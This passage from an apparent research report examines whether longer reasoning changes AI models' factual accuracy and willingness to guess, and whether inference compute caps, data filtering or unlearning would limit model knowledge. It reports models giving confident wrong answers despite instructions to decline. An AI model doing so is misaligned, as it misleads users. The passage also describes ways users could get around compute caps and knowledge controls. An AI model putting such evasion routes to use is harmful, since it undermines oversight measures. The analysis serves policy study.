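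The result for meanings still contrasts with the 25-point rise that Zhao and colleagues found in the same model. The difference could come from the effort levels, since one study compares low with medium and the other low with high. The kind of question may also matter. A model thinking about a real professor can recall true facts that make a guess seem plausible, while more thinking about an invented term may help it notice that nothing fits.

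Invented names are nevertheless a reasonable stand-in for rare ones. Across eight models, Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.78 between how often models declined questions about invented things and how often they declined questions about rare real things. The correlation was only 0.31 for invented and common things.

### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most training and testing give no credit for admitting uncertainty. To see how this works in reinforcement learning, suppose a model gives eight responses to a question: one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions. The table shows how far each kind of response scores above or below the group's average.

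| Scoring | Lucky guess | Each wrong guess | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, everything else 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Right 1, abstention 0, wrong −1 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Under the first rule, training discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong guesses, and only guesses can earn a reward, so the model learns to abstain less. Under the second rule, training encourages abstentions.

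A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if a model can avoid it by abstaining. MARGO subtracts a point for any response that isn't correct, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer. Wang and colleagues designed the method to reduce hallucinations, but they measure accuracy and don't report abstentions separately in their main results. Their models may recall more and still be just as willing to guess.

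Rewards for guessing explain why a model would answer too often, but not why it would answer more often after longer thinking. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning for reasoning relies heavily on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check, so long thinking in training would nearly always lead to an answer.

How developers train a model to reason also affects its factual accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. The table shows accuracy before and after one example of each kind of training.

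| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Reasoning training doesn't have to harm recall. All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both benchmarks. All three with only reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA, and all five with only fine-tuning had a lower average across the two benchmarks.

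Yao and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to hallucination, but their scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. In one of their examples, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit and never gave an answer. They found that it repeated a flawed line of thought in 17.8% of its failed SimpleQA responses, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of training. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unfinished responses rather than false statements. The researchers also compared existing models instead of training their own, so differences in data and size could explain part of the pattern.

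They also measured confidence by how consistently a model answered, rather than by phrases such as "fairly sure". They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives the same answer eight times out of ten, it should be right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, compared with 0.146 for its base model. For Qwen3-14B, which they class as trained by fine-tuning only, the gap was 0.183, up from 0.110.

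The study shows that some reasoning training makes agreement among a model's answers a less reliable sign that they are right. However, the study didn't vary thinking length, and an average gap doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough.

### How answering behavior has changed since 2025

In the AA-Omniscience benchmark, released in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if confident and tell them that declining is better than being wrong. Most models tested at release followed these instructions poorly. Only three of 36 gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. All but one attempted at least 65% of the questions.

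The table compares some of those results with two from 2026. The wrong shares are calculated from each model's accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its net score (right answers minus wrong ones). The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. "Neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
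|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 at high effort, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro at high effort, early 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | about 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort, late 2026, revised questions | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than any of the 2025 models in the table, mainly because it gets so many more questions right. When it doesn't get a question right, more than half the time it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, about as often as Claude 4.1 Opus did. The revised benchmark has different questions, so small differences between the two models mean little, but there is no sign that the newer model declines much more readily. Gemini 3 Pro declined almost no questions, and it gave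 wrong answers as often as Grok 4 despite being much more accurate.

More thinking doesn't seem to make Fable 5.2 guess more, at least at the higher effort levels. Its wrong answers went from about 13% at high effort to 12% at max, a difference that could be due to rounding. The OpenAI models from 2025 gave more wrong answers as effort rose from low to high, but the published results for Fable 5.2 don't cover that range.

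## Whether a compute cap leaves factual knowledge untouched

AI systems do better on many hard tasks when they can use more computation, so some researchers have proposed limiting it. Such a limit could stop a system from working on a problem for days. It would restrict factual recall much less, because most of the facts a model can recall take very little computation to produce.

### Who wants to cap inference compute

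Governments have mostly regulated training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that these rules and the UK's emerging code place no obligations on inference.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why this could matter. As a rough rule, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model as much as a 10^0.7-fold (about fivefold) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

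10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 10^27 operations,

which is well above both thresholds. Ord adds that the benefit varies greatly between tasks. It is largest when a program can check the solution or when people need a long time to find it, and neither is typical of remembering a date.

Aguirre (2025) makes the most explicit proposal for a cap in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for preventing superintelligence. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ operations for the total computation behind any model output, including training, and 10²⁰ operations per second for speed. It also describes chips that stop working after a licensed amount of inference until a regulator renews the license. Aguirre concedes that computation is a blunt measure because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

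*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests a softer version, in which cloud companies would track customers whose spending on inference passes a threshold tied to the model's training compute. This is more intrusive than counting training runs because someone has to learn what the computation is for. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that bans large training runs but permits inference on existing models. If dangerous models already existed, regulators would look for prohibited uses or check that chips run only approved models, and neither check depends on how long a model reasons.

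AI companies already have much of what they would need to enforce a compute cap. Ansari reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and limit each customer's requests or tokens per minute. They do this to bill customers and prevent abuse, but a regulator could use the same controls to restrict what a system can do.

### The argument that a cap spares knowledge

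The case for thinking that a cap would leave factual knowledge alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's factual knowledge is in its weights, which inference does not change.
2. Recalling a fact takes almost no computation.
3. The cap allows more computation than that.
4. Therefore the cap leaves the model's knowledge, and anything it can do with that knowledge alone, untouched.

Without search, a model's factual knowledge is in its weights. Li gives the example of Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from the 2023 contest. The newer model had probably learned facts in training that the older one lacked.

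Aguirre's limit is a partial exception because it includes training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a common recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 120N² operations, so a limit of 10²⁷ allows about 2.9 trillion parameters. That is nearly twice the size of the largest open model in Li's study, so the limit would constrain the knowledge of future models more than that of current ones.

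**Recall takes very little compute.** Processing a token takes roughly two operations for each active parameter. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 34 billion operations. A question and answer totaling 50 tokens take 1.7 trillion. Adding 477 thinking tokens, the average for GPT-5 at low effort on SimpleQA, brings the total to about 18 trillion. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, could in principle perform that many operations in about a fiftieth of a second.

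Models can recall some facts only with thinking, though recall takes little compute even then. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 recalled 62% of the facts directly and another 22% only with thinking, so about a quarter of the facts it could recall depended on thinking. The premise that recall needs "almost no computation" is therefore mostly true if the phrase means a few hundred tokens of thinking, but false if it means none.

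A compute cap leaves factual recall untouched only if it allows at least as much compute as recall needs. Aguirre's speed limit would let the Qwen model process about 3 billion tokens per second, so it would never interfere with a factual question, but a ban on thinking would interfere with many.

The conclusion therefore holds for a generous cap but not for a very strict one. A wide range of caps in between could block long projects while leaving recall nearly intact.

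### What each kind of cap would do

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between a strict setting and a looser one. A minus sign means the strict setting gives fewer correct or fewer wrong answers. Most of the measurements are Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis, and the search result comes from OpenRouter. The last column is inferred from the evidence, since none of these experiments was designed to test a regulatory cap.

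| Cap | Accuracy (measured) | Wrong answers (measured) | Likely effect (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking, instead of a little | GPT-5: −21; Gemini 2.5 Flash: −10; Claude Sonnet 4: −3 | GPT-5: +10; GPT-5 mini: +42; Gemini 2.5 Flash: −19 | Real loss of recall in models that store many facts they can't produce directly; wrong answers could go either way |
| A few hundred thinking tokens, instead of thousands | GPT-5: about −2; Gemini 2.5 Flash: over −6 | GPT-5: −9; GPT-5 mini: over −15; gpt-oss-20b: −25 | Small loss of recall if the model can finish thinking; often fewer wrong answers |
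| Thousands of thinking tokens, instead of more | Claude Fable 5.2, high instead of max effort: −2 | Claude Fable 5.2: about +1 | Little change in either |
| One sample, instead of a vote over 15 | o3-mini: 0; GPT-5 mini: about −1; Gemini 2.5 Flash: −4 | o3-mini: about +5; GPT-5 mini: +8 | Little loss of recall, but more false statements |
| One search turn, instead of up to 25 | GPT-5.6 Sol: −31 | Not measured | Large loss on facts missing from the weights |
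| A limit on operations per answer | Not measured | Not measured | Same as a token limit, but looser for models with fewer active parameters |

A ban on thinking would lower accuracy most on questions that combine facts. On FRAMES, GPT-5 would lose the 50 points it gained from thinking, though Claude Sonnet 4 would lose only about 2. Developers could reduce the loss by training models for direct recall, as Yang and colleagues did.

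Users might get some of the benefit back by adding filler to their prompts, as Brauer and colleagues did with DeepSeek V3. A cap that counts only generated tokens would not include this filler.

How a limit of a few hundred tokens affects recall depends largely on how the provider enforces it. GPT-5 at low effort is trained to reason briefly and finishes, whereas a 256-token budget often cut Gemini 2.5 Flash off. A regulator who wanted to preserve recall would do better to require a low effort setting than to cut every model off at the same point.

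A limit of thousands of tokens would allow nearly all the recall that researchers have measured. The main reason for doubt is that Gemini 3 Pro scored 9 points higher on AA-Omniscience at high effort than at low effort. The published results don't give the number of tokens used at each level, so it is unclear which limit would have prevented that gain.

A limit on samples hurts more when the user can check the answers. Someone trying to recover a forgotten title can look up ten candidates and keep the one that exists. For that user, pass@k matters more than the accuracy of a vote. Users can also easily get around such a limit by asking again. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day if the questions are short.

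Of the limits in the table, only the limit on search removes a source of facts. The 31-point loss comes from questions that ask for complete lists, which need more searching than most. One search is often enough to find a single well-documented fact.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Turning off a model's thinking mode doesn't always stop it from reasoning in writing. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with thinking turned off, or set to the minimum for the one model that can't turn it off. They used another model, GPT-5.5, to label whether the text before each final answer contained a reasoning step, such as a calculation or a comparison. Its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time.

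| Type of question | Reasoning present, thinking off | Reasoning present, thinking off and told to give only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

The stricter instruction also lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely. A more restrictive method starts the model's response with "The answer is" and lets it continue from there. In four models, this lowered open-ended accuracy from 84% to 33%, counting only the first answer given.

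These results are weaker evidence about factual recall than the percentages suggest, because all the open-ended questions were mathematics problems. A model can write out the steps of a calculation, but there may be no steps to write out when it recalls the year a town was founded. The results by subject give mixed support for this distinction. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer 95.5% of the time in the humanities and 36.4% in science and mathematics. For Qwen3-4B the two rates were almost equal, and DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly always added text in both subject groups.

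A cap that counts only hidden thinking tokens would therefore leave a gap. Providers could close it by counting every token the model generates, but then the cap would also restrict long answers that contain no reasoning, such as a translated chapter.

The same behavior could affect how much accuracy models appear to lose without thinking. Zhao and colleagues asked models to put the answer on its own line after the word "Answer:", which left room for reasoning above it. If models used that room, their accuracy with no reasoning at all would be lower than the reported figures. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* asked for the answer alone, so its results should be less affected.

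### Why counting operations barely limits knowledge

A limit on arithmetic operations looks more precise than a limit on tokens, since it covers thinking, visible reasoning and filler alike. The number of operations is approximately

2 × active parameters × tokens.

Total parameters, which matter more for storing facts, don't appear in this formula. Suppose the limit is 10¹⁵ operations per answer. An ordinary model with 397 billion parameters could process about 1,300 tokens. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has the same total and can store a similar number of facts, could process about 29,000.

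The limit would have to be below 1.7 trillion operations to stop the Qwen model from answering a 50-token factual question directly. Under that limit, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters would have to stop after about 100 tokens, including the question. A cap that strict would prevent small models from writing a short email, and a developer could still avoid it by building a model with more experts and fewer active parameters.

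A compute cap would also be nearly impossible to enforce on people who run models themselves. At 8 bits per parameter, the Qwen model takes up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how regulators could find hidden AI hardware and concludes that detection fails first as facilities get smaller. Satellites can reliably find sites with around 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. Ansari similarly finds that none of the 20 inference controls studied is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models.

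### What does limit knowledge

Shrinking a model makes it lose mostly rare facts, while better training can preserve much of its reasoning skill. A small modern model can therefore reason well but know little, roughly the opposite of a large model under a strict compute cap. The drawback is that shrinking removes harmless rare facts along with dangerous ones.

Developers can instead leave text on a particular subject out of the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its failure rate doubled, but it still did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

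The result is hard to apply to factual knowledge, because a hacking test measures skill as well as facts. A model with enough skill in software can work out many attacks that were not in its training data. The tested model's weights are also public, so anyone with enough computing power can train it on the missing material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering more directly by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without text about dangerous biology. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and larger ones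 might infer more from the remaining text.

**Unlearning** is further training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly made the facts harder to recall without removing them from the weights.

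If unlearning leaves a fact stored but hard to reach, thinking might recover it, as it does for other hard-to-reach facts. A cap on thinking could then make unlearning more effective. This is a guess, and testing it would require asking models that have undergone unlearning the same questions at several thinking lengths.

Ansari finds that all the major providers already control which tools a model may use, so they can easily withhold search. Users can easily get around this by searching separately and pasting in the results. Withholding search works best together with filtering, since each covers a weakness of the other, but neither helps much if a quick web search turns up the information.

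### Whether knowledge is enough for hard tasks

A defender of compute caps could accept all of this and reply that it hardly matters, because knowing many facts isn't enough to break into a network or design a drug. Those tasks take long stretches of work, which a cap would prevent.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this for long technical tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A limit of 10,000 tokens per task would rule out nearly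 all of this work but leave factual recall almost intact.

Results from medicine support the reply less well. On the hard part of HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to grade responses to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's report, puts that budget at about 16,000 tokens. A model can give its best medical advice with a tiny fraction of the compute a long cyberattack needs, so a cap designed to stop the attack wouldn't affect the advice.

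Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, kept rising well beyond the usual budget of 64,000 tokens. Some of that gain came from guessing until an answer was accepted, so it isn't clear evidence that answering knowledge questions benefits from millions of tokens. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each question, and in one version of the test they learned after each attempt whether it was right. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback mattered more on the exam than on most other benchmarks. An ordinary user can't provide it without already having the answer.

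The reply is weakest when a person does the reasoning. A skilled chemist may need only a reaction temperature or the name of a substitute ingredient, and can work out the rest of the procedure. Each question is short, so no plausible compute cap would block it. The limits that matter for this user are what the model has stored and whether it answers.

Even for long tasks, a cap has to apply to the whole task. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to a model to 16,000 thinking tokens, yet whole attempts used up to 30 million tokens on the non-cyber benchmarks. When the text grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from there. A user could carry work from one capped answer to the next in the same way, so a provider would have to recognize which requests belong together and add up their computation. Splitting the work among several accounts would make that harder.
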